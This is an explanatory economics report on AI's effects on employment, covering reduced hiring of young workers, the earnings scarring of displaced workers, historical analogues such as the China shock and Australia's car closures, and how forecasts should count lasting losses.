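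Before the launch, older people in exposed jobs were less likely than others to stop working, even after adjusting for education and pay. For every 18 points of exposure, the chance of stopping within a year was 0.55 percentage points lower. After the launch, that difference shrank by 0.50 percentage points and nearly disappeared. The model's predicted chance of stopping work rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent for computer programmers and from 13.5 to 13.7 percent for painters.

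The study found some evidence that more older people in exposed jobs have ended up looking for work, but none yet of a wave of early retirement. The headline about careers ending early therefore goes further than the study. For every 18 points of exposure, the chance of becoming unemployed rose by a statistically significant 0.28 points. The estimate for leaving the labour force was just as large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the estimate for people who described themselves as retired was only 0.02 points.

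The study also can't separate layoffs from resignations. Sanzenbacher warns that something other than AI, such as cuts to government research funding, may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. A boom in AI start-ups could instead hide some of the damage.

### Fewer openings for people in their early twenties

The largest effect measured so far is on young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of employers, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

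From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed at the start). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. This can be true even if Sanzenbacher is right that more older people are leaving exposed jobs, since employers may be replacing them with other experienced people.

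Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both how often young workers left their jobs and how often they were hired. After 2022, young people in exposed jobs became less likely to leave, and their rate of leaving fell at least as much as in less exposed jobs. Layoffs would have raised that rate, so the gap in young employment between more and less exposed jobs came from reduced hiring. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 have since grown too old for that age group, so the shortfall consists largely of people who were never hired into these jobs.

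None of them would appear in a count of displaced workers, and neither would freelancers. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, an essay by an economist who has studied AI and jobs, cites research showing that postings for writing and coding work on a large freelancing platform fell 21 percent relative to postings for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release.

Layoffs may matter more for some experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment claims that college graduates in jobs exposed to AI have had higher layoff rates.

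### How much of the gap did AI cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the 19 percent is not an estimate of what AI caused. Their best evidence that AI played a part comes from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, which they used to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where people mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. There was no such decline in occupations where people mostly worked with AI. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms, or adjust for interest rates and remote work.

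Other results make the gap look smaller, or older than AI:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be best at exactly what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.
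- **Earlier trends.** Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic. It has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, relative to the least exposed jobs, and 13 of those points only undid the boom.
- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree on a gap of more than 20 points. The 19 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.
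- **Timing.** SIEPR points out that AI could do little in 2022, when hiring began to fall. In a version of the analysis with more controls, the decline only becomes noticeable in 2024.

Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after adjusting for remote work. *The Bottom Rung* replies that they measured remote work at each firm but AI exposure only by occupation. Because the two overlap heavily, a statistical test will tend to attribute their shared effect to whichever one the researchers measured better.

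Researchers using other data have found declines too. According to Meng and Chen, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that employment at ages 22 to 24 had fallen by a relative 12.4 percent by mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of that to interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the résumés of 62 million Americans and found that firms hired fewer junior workers once they began adopting AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but no sign that firms adopting chatbots accounted for it. The American résumé study identified adopters by whether they advertised for AI specialists, and such firms may differ from others in many ways.

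Since 2022, young people have likely found it harder to get office jobs exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, and a larger part since 2024, but nobody has a good estimate of how large.

### What happens to people who start at a bad time?

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll records fell by only 2 percent, because employment in less exposed jobs grew. Many of those who missed out on an exposed job must have found other work. Their losses depend on how much worse that work is and how long it stays worse.

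No one has yet followed these people long enough to know the lasting effects. The closest evidence comes from people who left education in a recession, when employers also cut hiring. Researchers compare people who graduated in years or places with high unemployment to people who graduated when or where it was low. They don't compare graduates who found good jobs with classmates who did not, because those classmates may have been weaker candidates.

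The economist Lisa Kahn followed white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in their graduation year lowered their starting wages by 6 to 7 percent. The loss shrank slowly and was still about 2.5 percent after 15 years. Her sample was small and included the severe recession of the early 1980s.

Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found smaller and shorter losses in a much larger set of Canadian records. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by about 5 percentage points, cut graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten. Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter later studied Americans of all education levels who entered the job market between 1976 and 2015. Their losses also lasted about a decade and were largest for people who had not finished high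 school and for nonwhite people.

A decade is a reasonable estimate of how long earnings take to recover, though it took longer for the graduates Kahn studied. Health may follow a different course. In another study, Schwandt and von Wachter found that Americans who entered the job market in the early 1980s recession had higher death rates from their late thirties onwards and earned less in middle age.

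### Would the losses fade if hiring never recovered?

In the Canadian records, many graduates started at smaller firms that paid less and caught up by moving to better ones over the following years. Those from less advantaged backgrounds or programmes moved up less, and some never fully recovered. Catching up this way depends on better employers having openings for people with a few years of ordinary experience, which they usually do once a recession ends.

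A lasting fall in demand for beginners could remove those openings. Suppose a graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst takes a job in a shop in 2025. In a normal recovery, banks would be hiring junior analysts again by 2028. But if AI does the junior work, banks may only want people with experience, which she would have no way to get. She would also be competing with everyone who graduated after her.

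An earnings loss that starts at 9 percent and fades evenly over ten years adds up to roughly half a year's pay, while one that stays at 9 percent for a 40-year career adds up to 3.6 years' pay. These figures aren't forecasts and leave out discounting, but they show why the recession estimates could be far too low.

Estimates based on recessions could also be too high, because recessions hurt nearly every employer at once, while young people's employment in jobs less exposed to AI has been growing. A graduate who moves into one of those jobs early may build a good career there. Lichtenberg reports that college students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to less exposed jobs. When AT&T automated telephone switching, young women who entered the job market afterwards found other work at the same rate as before.

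If young people adapt as well this time, the lasting harm could fall mainly on those who had already trained for an exposed occupation when hiring dropped. That harm would be hard to detect. The recession studies compare people who graduated in a recession with people who graduated into a better job market a few years earlier or later, but if the drop in hiring is permanent, later graduates won't find a better market. Researchers would have to compare people who trained for different occupations, and those groups already differed before AI arrived.

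## What changes when many people lose their jobs at once?

Losing a long-held job reduces earnings more when many other people are looking for work. Among American men displaced between 1980 and 2005, the lasting loss of earnings was about twice as large when unemployment was very high as when it was low. AI could create similar conditions, but only if it removes jobs faster than others open up, or if it also removes the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

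### Losing a job in good years and bad

Davis and von Wachter used Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 to study long-tenured men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs at larger firms. They estimated the present value of the earnings these men lost over 20 years, separately for each year of layoffs.

Men who were laid off lost an average of 1.7 years' worth of their previous earnings. The average was 1.4 years' worth if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent.

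| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of old earnings | Loss as a share of expected earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5 to 5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6 to 6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7 to 7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Davis and von Wachter found that men displaced in recessions earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, while men displaced in better times earned 25 percent less. Ten to 20 years later, the losses were still 15 to 20 percent for men displaced in recessions and about 10 percent for the others. Each extra percentage point of unemployment added about 0.23 years of earnings, or 12 weeks' pay, to the loss. Once the researchers accounted for the unemployment rate, it made no significant difference whether the year counted as a recession.

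Losing a job in a recession was especially costly for young men and for women. Men in their twenties lost 1.7 years of earnings if displaced in an expansion and 4.0 years in a recession. For women aged 21 to 50, the figures were 1.3 and 3.3 years. The effect on mortality may also depend on timing, since in Finland the risk of death rose most for people displaced at the start of the 1990s slump.

More people also lose their jobs in a slump. The share of long-tenured men displaced in a year rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983. If two and a half times as many workers are displaced and the loss per worker doubles, the total loss is five times as large.

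The 2.8-year figure depends on a single episode, because unemployment was above 8 percent for only about two years of the period, all in the early 1980s, when heavy industry was also shrinking. Richard Rogerson pointed out in a comment published with the study that recessions displace relatively more long-tenured workers, who have more to lose. But this can't explain much of the gap, because the loss among men with at least six years in the job was still 1.8 years in expansions and 3.0 in recessions.

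In another published comment, Robert Hall argued that firms have reason to lay off people who earn more than they produce, and whose pay might have fallen even without a layoff. If so, the workers they keep should be earning less than they produce, and their pay should rise afterwards. Von Wachter's data showed no such rise. Hall found this impressive but not decisive, because a struggling firm might have held down its remaining workers' pay. He did not seriously doubt the losses in the first few years, but he was less sure that they were permanent.

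### Why standard models miss most of the loss

Economists often study unemployment with search models, in which workers and employers take time to find each other. Davis and von Wachter simulated a basic version of the best-known one, developed by Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides. In the model, losing a job reduced earnings over 20 years by 1.3 percent, while the actual loss was 11.9 percent.

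The model gives such a small loss because all workers earn the same wage at any given time, so displaced workers lose pay only while unemployed. Unemployment lasts two or three months if the model matches American job-finding rates. Two months' pay is about 1.3 percent of 20 years' earnings, discounted at 5 percent.

Hall explained the same result from the employer's side:

1. Recruiting costs an employer about $66 for each day a job stands open, and filling the job takes about 16 days. A new hire therefore costs about $1,000.
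2. In the model, employers keep advertising jobs until a new hire is worth only what it costs to find one. The employer's stake in a new hire is therefore also about $1,000.
3. If the worker and the employer share the gains from the job equally, the worker's stake is about $1,000 too.

The men in the earnings records lost an average of about $77,600 in earnings, in 2000 dollars. They had held their jobs for years, whereas Hall's calculation describes a new hire. A better model would need to explain how a worker comes to have so much more to lose after years in a job.

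Davis and von Wachter also tried a model by Simon Burgess and Hélène Turon in which people restart in low-paid jobs and gradually move to better ones. The model produced losses of 2.4 to 2.7 percent, still less than a quarter of the real figure. These losses barely changed with the state of the economy, partly because recessions in the model destroy jobs that were already worth little. A forecaster using either model to study AI could predict the unemployment rate correctly and still miss most of the harm to displaced workers.

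### Competing for fewer good jobs

When many people lose their jobs at once, the most obvious effect is more applicants for each vacancy. Under a common assumption in search models, doubling the number of job seekers per vacancy reduces each person's chance of finding work by about 29 percent. A search that would have taken two and a half months then takes about three and a half. An extra month without pay is small compared with the 1.4-year gap between the best and worst times to lose a job, so most of that gap must come from what happens after people find work.

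Employers can also become choosier. Suppose an insurer spends $6,000 to fill a clerk's job and, in a normal year, earns back $100 for each point the new clerk scored on a skills test, so it's worth hiring anyone who scores at least 60. In a slump, each point brings in only $80, and applicants need at least 75. A displaced clerk who scores 70 would have been hired as a clerk again in a normal year, but now she becomes a receptionist and her pay falls from $30 an hour to $24.

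This is the main idea of Huckfeldt's model in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2021). He first used the Displaced Worker Survey to study 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job and found another. Those who moved to a lower-paying occupation lost about 13 percent more weekly pay than those who stayed in the same occupation. Those who moved to a higher-paying occupation had no extra loss. People displaced in recessions were about 3 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation.

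Moving down also did more lasting damage to pay after a recession. Among people displaced more than two years before the survey, it reduced pay by an extra 18 percent for those who had lost their jobs in a recession, compared with 12 percent for those who had lost them in good times. In a separate survey that followed people for longer, those who returned to their old occupation recovered within four years, while those who changed occupation were still earning about 10 percent less after ten years.

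People who move down to lower-skill jobs may differ from those who don't in ways that would have lowered their pay anyway. But Huckfeldt's model shows that stricter hiring could explain much of the pattern. The model reproduced 71 percent of the increase in the cost of job loss between years of low and high unemployment, while a version without lower-skill jobs reproduced only 25 percent. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining traced most of the wage loss to lower-paying employers, so a slump there might lower pay by keeping displaced workers out of better-paying employers rather than better occupations.

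Crowding can also lower pay in the occupations people move into. Suppose 100 displaced clerks who earned $30 an hour look for work in a town with 1,000 receptionists, and employers will hire them all only if receptionists' pay falls by 5 percent, from $24 an hour to $22.80. Each clerk then loses $7.20 an hour instead of $6, or $720 an hour for the group. The original receptionists together lose $1,200 an hour, although none has lost a job.

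These numbers are invented, and how far pay falls depends on how many more receptionists employers would hire at a lower wage. But they show how a study of displaced workers could miss most of the loss to workers.

### When the losses fall on one place or one industry

Job losses that are small nationally can still do lasting harm where they are concentrated. Competition from China eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs over seven years, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025). American employers lay off several times that many people in a quarter. But the losses from Chinese competition fell mostly on places that made the same goods as China. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that wages in those places stayed low and unemployment stayed high for at least a decade.

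In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2013) followed individual workers who had been in manufacturing in 1991, wherever they went next. Between 1992 and 2007, those whose industries faced the most new competition earned less in total and were more likely to receive disability benefits. Many well-paid workers changed employers with little loss of earnings, but low-paid workers found this harder.

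*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) extended the evidence to 2019 and found that the areas exposed to Chinese import competition eventually recovered, but many of their workers did not. After 2010, these areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. Many of the new jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and other services that tend to pay less than other industries for similar workers. The growth came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. People who had worked in manufacturing were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid work, and less likely to work in another area.

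The damage lasted even after the number of local jobs had recovered. Job counts could easily mislead in the same way with AI if new jobs appear in the same cities but go to people who have just left college.

Australia's car industry is a smaller but more complete example. Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced in 2013 and early 2014 that they would stop making cars there, and closed their plants in 2016 and 2017. About 14,000 people lost their jobs, including workers at some 50 suppliers. Australia was not in a recession, but there were no other car plants to hire them.

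*Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, de New and Johnston, 2025) used tax and health records to compare manual workers in the car industry with people in the same detailed occupation in construction and other manufacturing. For example, a forklift driver at a car plant might be compared with one at a drinks factory. The comparison group came from the same two states but away from the plants, to keep the closures from affecting it.

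Employment and pay changed little between the announcements and the closures, even though workers had about three years' notice. Both then fell and had recovered little within five years. Older, lower-skilled workers lost 44 percent of their salary income, and their employment rate fell by 11 percentage points. Some had become self-employed, so their total income probably fell by less. Younger, higher-skilled workers, such as electricians, had only modest losses.

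The workers did not use more mental healthcare. Abayasekara and colleagues suggest that unusually generous support may have helped, including redundancy payments that typically ranged from 80,000 to 117,000 Australian dollars. Losing a job along with everyone else may also carry less stigma. But people can be distressed without seeking treatment, so the workers' mental health may still have suffered.

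### Would a wave of AI layoffs act like a recession?

In most recessions, people and firms cut their spending, so nearly every employer needs fewer workers. But an insurer that replaces clerks with software may still handle as many claims as before, or more. If the people who gain from the savings spend them, that spending can support jobs elsewhere.

Such offsets can be large, as the China shock shows. *Places versus people* cites evidence that job losses were more limited in Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, than in the United States and Britain. In Japan, areas whose industries faced rising Chinese imports even gained jobs, because firms there used cheaper imported parts and exported more.

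But laid-off clerks cut their spending immediately, while new jobs take time to appear. The money saved might also go into equipment that takes few people to build or run. AI could therefore raise output and still leave too few job openings for a while. The 2.8-year loss is a reasonable warning for that situation, but a large number of AI layoffs isn't enough reason to apply it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, explain why job losses tend to come before new hiring. They work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI systems. An established firm already has customers and a product, so it can use AI to cut hours as soon as the technology works. A new business has to build something, test it and find customers before it hires. Until then, the founder's own work does not appear in payroll statistics.

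As computers spread between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added about 2.8 million jobs a year, while older firms lost about 1 million on balance. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers on company payrolls. New firms start for many reasons, so these figures don't show that computers created those jobs.

Esposito and Zhang then simulated what would happen if AI used computing power 50 percent more efficiently and new projects took less effort to start. They assumed that existing products take time to reach more customers.

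| How fast the improvement spreads | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours back to normal |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | After about 3 years |
| Over seven years | 0.23% | After about 7 years |

When the improvement took two years to spread, the largest fall was usually between 1 and 2 percent. The improvement is the same size in every case, so adoption speed matters a great deal in the model.

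The seven-year result offers little reassurance about displaced workers. The model has one representative household and flexible wages, so nobody in it is unemployed, loses valuable skills or starts again at a worse employer. Total hours could fall by only 0.23 percent even if many people lost their jobs, as long as others were being hired. The simulation also covers a single improvement, whereas AI keeps improving. People who value extra leisure more would still be working fewer hours after 15 years.

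So far, American payroll data do not show the fall in jobs that a sudden improvement in AI would cause. Between late 2022 and early 2026, existing workplaces lost slightly more jobs in industries more exposed to AI, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Esposito and Zhang point out that this result is consistent with either a slow spread of AI or no effect. Delays in recording new work could also make AI's effect look worse than it is. If new paid work took one to three years to enter the statistics, a true fall of 0.23 percent would show up as 0.6 to 1 percent.

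### More layoffs, more occupations or more layoffs per person

People who say AI will remove jobs faster may mean there will be more layoffs each year. Whether this makes each layoff more costly depends on how quickly people find work. Suppose AI displaces an extra 3.6 million Americans over three years, or 100,000 a month, and each takes three months to find a job. About 300,000 more people would then be unemployed at any time, adding about 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

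Suppose the same 3.6 million people lose their jobs in one year, and the crowding doubles the average search to six months. Layoffs happen three times as fast, but unemployment rises six times as much, by 1.8 million people, or about 1.1 percentage points. At the rate Davis and von Wachter found, the lasting loss per displaced worker would rise by about two weeks' pay in the slower case and three months' pay in the faster one. Workers displaced for other reasons at the same time would have the same extra loss. These figures assume that unemployment caused by AI does as much harm as unemployment in past slumps, and nobody knows whether it does.

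AI may also reach many occupations at the same time, which could make job loss more costly even when unemployment is low. If AI replaces only claims clerks, a displaced clerk can move into payroll or customer service and still use much of what she knows. If it replaces all three kinds of worker within a few years, she may have to take unrelated work, such as a job in a shop that is short of staff. Huckfeldt's results suggest that her loss would then be larger and last longer than if she had found similar work. The evidence from the Australian closures is consistent with this, since the workers who suffered most were those whose skills were hardest to use elsewhere.

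Plentiful vacancies are therefore only partly reassuring. If they are mainly for nurses and electricians, they do little to help a 55-year-old clerk in the short run. And if employers delay many AI layoffs until the next recession, as Goldman expects, workers could face weak demand and a shortage of similar jobs at the same time.

A person can also lose several jobs to AI, one after another. Suppose a layoff cuts the clerk's pay by 20 percent in the first year, and the loss then shrinks by 4 percentage points a year until it disappears. One layoff costs her 0.6 years of pay in total. If she is laid off twice more, at three-year intervals, and each layoff returns her to the 20 percent loss, the total is about 1.6 years of pay.

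Three people laid off once each would together lose 1.8 years of pay, slightly more than the worker laid off three times, but each would lose less than she does. She could lose more than in this example if each new job is in a lower-paying occupation than the last. A monthly count of layoffs would be the same whether three people lose one job each or one person loses three. Only records that follow people from job to job can show whether AI is displacing many workers once or the same workers repeatedly.

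## How should a forecast count the lasting costs?

Forecasters usually describe AI's effect on work by estimating how many people will lose their jobs and how far unemployment will rise. Neither number includes the pay that people keep losing after they find new work, which is usually most of the cost for long-tenured workers. To count that lost pay, forecasters also need to estimate the loss per person, and the total depends heavily on how many people that loss applies to.

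### How low unemployment can hide large losses

If AI displaced 11 million Americans at an even pace over ten years, and each took three months to find another job, only about 275,000 more people than usual would be unemployed at any time. That would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Together the 11 million spend 2.75 million years out of work. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a displaced worker loses 1.4 years of earnings in all when unemployment is low. If each of the 11 million loses that much, the total is 15.4 million years of earnings, and time without work accounts for less than a fifth of it.

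Some forecasting models, by design, leave out any lasting loss of pay after displaced workers find new jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates three paths for the American economy up to 2030. The working paper comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its model separates cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, which AI can affect, from all other occupations, which it can't. In the model, a displaced clerk who becomes a care worker earns as much as every other care worker from the start, with no penalty for lost seniority or skills. The paper lists this among the model's limitations.

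Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes a middle scenario in which AI has displaced 2.5 percent of all workers from cognitive jobs by 2030, and 1.8 percent have already moved to other kinds of work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment rises only to 4.6 percent in this scenario. The model treats the 1.8 percent, roughly 3 million people, as fully established in their new occupations, but in practice displaced workers have often still earned less ten years later.

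### What the main forecasts measure

The best-known forecasts count different things, so a larger percentage in one does not necessarily mean more harm.

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, early 2026 | Workers displaced | 6 to 7% | About ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Workers displaced | Up to 9% | The transition to AI |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment rate | 10 to 20% | Within one to five years |
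| Anthropic's extreme scenario | Unemployment rate | Nearly 12% | By 2030 |
| Expert survey, if AI advances rapidly | Share of adults working or looking for work | 55%, down from 62.6% | By 2050 |

Goldman's earlier forecast included a peak rise in unemployment of only about 0.6 percentage points, or 1 million people, according to Edwards (2026) in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*. That figure assumes a gradual change. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), the economist Joseph Briggs warns that the effects would be much larger if more of the job losses came early.

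Briggs's October estimate of 9 percent is about 15 million people. It rests on how jobs responded to earlier technologies, as 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, explains for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. When technology raised productivity by 1 percent, an extra 0.5 to 0.6 percent of workers left their jobs in total, and hiring fell by about 0.2 percentage points.
2. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent eventually. Multiplying by 15 gives up to 9 percent of workers leaving their jobs, and slower hiring that lowers employment by another 3 percent.
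3. Each 1 percent gain in productivity also raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at the peak, but this effect faded after about two years.

In the last step, the rise in unemployment depends heavily on how fast the gain arrives. A 15 percent gain spread evenly over ten years is 1.5 percent a year, and each year's gain adds about half a point to unemployment before the effect fades. If the whole gain arrived at once, unemployment would rise by 4.5 to 6 points under the same rule. Nobody has observed a jump of that size, so the rule might not hold.

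Goldman also uses "displaced" more broadly than displacement research does. The separations behind the estimate include people who quit, and in June Briggs described the same 15 million as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", according to Lichtenberg.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. He offered this as a warning rather than a calculation. In a labour force of about 170 million, unemployment at that level would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more people unemployed at one time than in January 2026. Some would be young people who had never had a job.

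He has since changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. In May 2026 he stressed that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, people can do more of the remaining 10 percent (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). A month later he wrote that large and lasting job losses were still quite possible, even if governments and companies tried to soften them (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026).

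Unemployment is far below 10 percent, but that is weak evidence about what it will be in 2030. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the difference between a mild outcome and an extreme one appears after 2027. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts on AI and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and robots can do nearly all household and factory work.

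Even then, they expected unemployment of only about 6 percent, according to a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. But they also expected many people to stop looking for work, and those people do not count as unemployed. The participants attributed about half of the fall in the table to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. They were very unsure about the size of the fall, with an 80 percent range for participation in 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent.

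A loss of 1.4 years' earnings would be far too small for someone who stops working ten years early but wanted to continue. But some of the 10 million might retire happily in a richer economy, and others might never have started work. The survey doesn't separate these groups.

Most of the experts' disagreement came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than when it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement about jobs.

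### From job losses to a total

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

total loss = people displaced × share who resemble the workers studied × loss per person

If 11 million people are displaced, which is close to Goldman's 6 to 7 percent, and all of them resemble the men Davis and von Wachter studied, the loss per person is 1.4 years of earnings in a good job market and 2.8 in a bad one. The total is 15.4 million or 30.8 million worker-years. A worker-year is one year of a displaced person's old pay, with later losses discounted.

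Many of the 11 million would not resemble those men. Only about 45 percent of the Americans displaced from 2023 to 2025 were long-tenured. The table shows what happens if the full loss applies to half of the people displaced. Its last two rows assume that the other half lose 0.4 years of earnings in a good job market and 0.8 in a bad one. Those two figures are invented.

| Assumption | Good job market | Bad job market |
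|---|---|---|
| All 11 million have the full loss | 15.4 million | 30.8 million |
| Half have the full loss and the others lose nothing | 7.7 million | 15.4 million |
| Half have the full loss and the others a smaller one | 9.9 million | 19.8 million |
| As in the row above, but only 5.5 million people are displaced | 5.0 million | 9.9 million |

In the last row, 11 million jobs still disappear, but employers remove half of them by not replacing people who retire or leave. This cuts the total to about a third of the starting figure, but that total leaves out the young people whom employers would otherwise have hired. If 5.5 million of them each lost half a year's pay, roughly what a graduate loses by starting work in a recession, that would add 2.75 million worker-years.

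The split between layoffs and reduced hiring is hard to predict. Goldman looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, such as photo processors, typists and travel agents, and found that employment fell by an average of 25 percent in five years. The yearly rate at which people left their jobs rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. So far, though, employers seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people.

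The mix of layoffs and reduced hiring could change as AI gets cheaper. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a job market in which 300 people compete with AI systems. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, layoffs accounted for about 60 percent of human job losses. When it cost as much as a human, firms laid nobody off, and all of the losses came from firms hiring fewer people. The simulation's numbers are arbitrary, but the shift is a reason not to assume that today's pattern will last.

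A forecaster also has to assume a good job market, a bad one, or a mix. If 3.3 million of the 11 million lose their jobs in a severe slump and the rest in good times, and all have the full loss, the total is 20 million worker-years. Job losses are likely to cluster in slumps this way. Lichtenberg reports that in Goldman's 25 occupations, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

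In a late-2026 survey of macroeconomists, the most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). They thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. Such a recession might slow the spread of AI or push struggling firms to automate, so its effect on AI layoffs is unclear.

Goldman's newer figure of 15 million displaced people would raise every total in the table by just over a third. Amodei's figure of 10 to 20 percent unemployment can't go into the formula directly, because an unemployment rate doesn't show how many people lose a job or how long they are out of work. Unemployment that high is also mostly outside the range of the earnings data.

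### Ways to count too much

Ordinary turnover is so large that even a small part of it can far exceed the effect of AI. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, a month with few layoffs by historical standards. At that rate they would lay off 192 million in ten years, 17 times the 11 million in the example. By Goldman's count, which Wilkins cites, employers had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs by October 2026, about four days' worth at the September rate. A forecast of AI's effects should therefore include only the layoffs that AI adds. If insurers normally lay off 10,000 clerks a year and AI raises the number to 12,000, it should count the extra 2,000.

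Changing occupations is not the same as being displaced either. The consultancy McKinsey projects that 6 to 16 million Americans may need to switch occupations by 2035. The midpoint happens to be 11 million, but many of these people could find a new job before losing the old one.

A bigger error is to apply a displaced worker's loss to everyone in an exposed or declining occupation. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how policy studies have used a well-known set of scores from 2023, which count a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. About 19 percent of American workers, or roughly 30 million people, had at least half of their tasks exposed. Multiplying that number by 1.4 gives 42 million worker-years, even if none of those people has lost a job. The scores are also unstable. When researchers applied the same method with three AI models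 from 2026, the average score differed 3.6-fold between models.

The small average loss that Edin and colleagues found for declining occupations in Sweden covers everyone in those occupations, including those who lost their jobs. A forecaster can use either that average or the large loss for displaced workers alone, but adding the two counts the displaced workers twice.

A forecast can also count health costs twice. If a man becomes depressed after a layoff and works less, the earnings records already include his lost pay, and adding a separate estimate of work lost to depression would count it again. Early deaths are harder to handle. In Pennsylvania, lower earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the lasting rise in deaths. Suppose a forecaster values a worker's lost income at $100,000 and the harm to health at $40,000. If the first figure is meant to cover everything the income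 would have bought, including better health, then by the Pennsylvania estimate only $10,000 to $20,000 of the second is new. It seems better to report deaths separately, since nobody knows how much of the increase lost pay caused.

The last error is to count everything workers lose as lost output. Some of what they lose may be an employer wage premium that goes to someone else. In Washington State, lost premiums made up 17 percent of the wage loss. If the same share applied to the 15.4 million worker-years, about 12.8 million might be a loss to the economy. With the German share of 75 percent, that figure would be 3.9 million. Workers would lose 15.4 million in both cases, so a forecast needs one total for workers and another for the economy.

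### What past job losses cannot show

In every episode that economists have studied, most occupations survived, so displaced workers usually had other occupations to move into. Anthropic suggests in a policy paper that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor". If that happened, a person could lose all of their remaining earnings. For someone with 20 working years left and steady pay, that loss has a present value of about 13 years of earnings at the 5 percent discount rate, more than nine times the 1.4-year figure. Studies of past layoffs can't show how likely this is. The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues don't test this possibility, because they assume that AI can't do physical work until 2030.

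There is also no historical example of growth fast enough to make up for losses on this scale within a few years. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year by 2030, and pay outside cognitive work ends up 34 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Suppose the insurance clerk, who earned $30 an hour, moves to a care job that would have paid $20 without AI. The 34 percent rise brings that to $26.80, so her loss shrinks from $10 an hour to $3.20. Her loss would shrink less if newcomers start on lower pay, which the model does not include.

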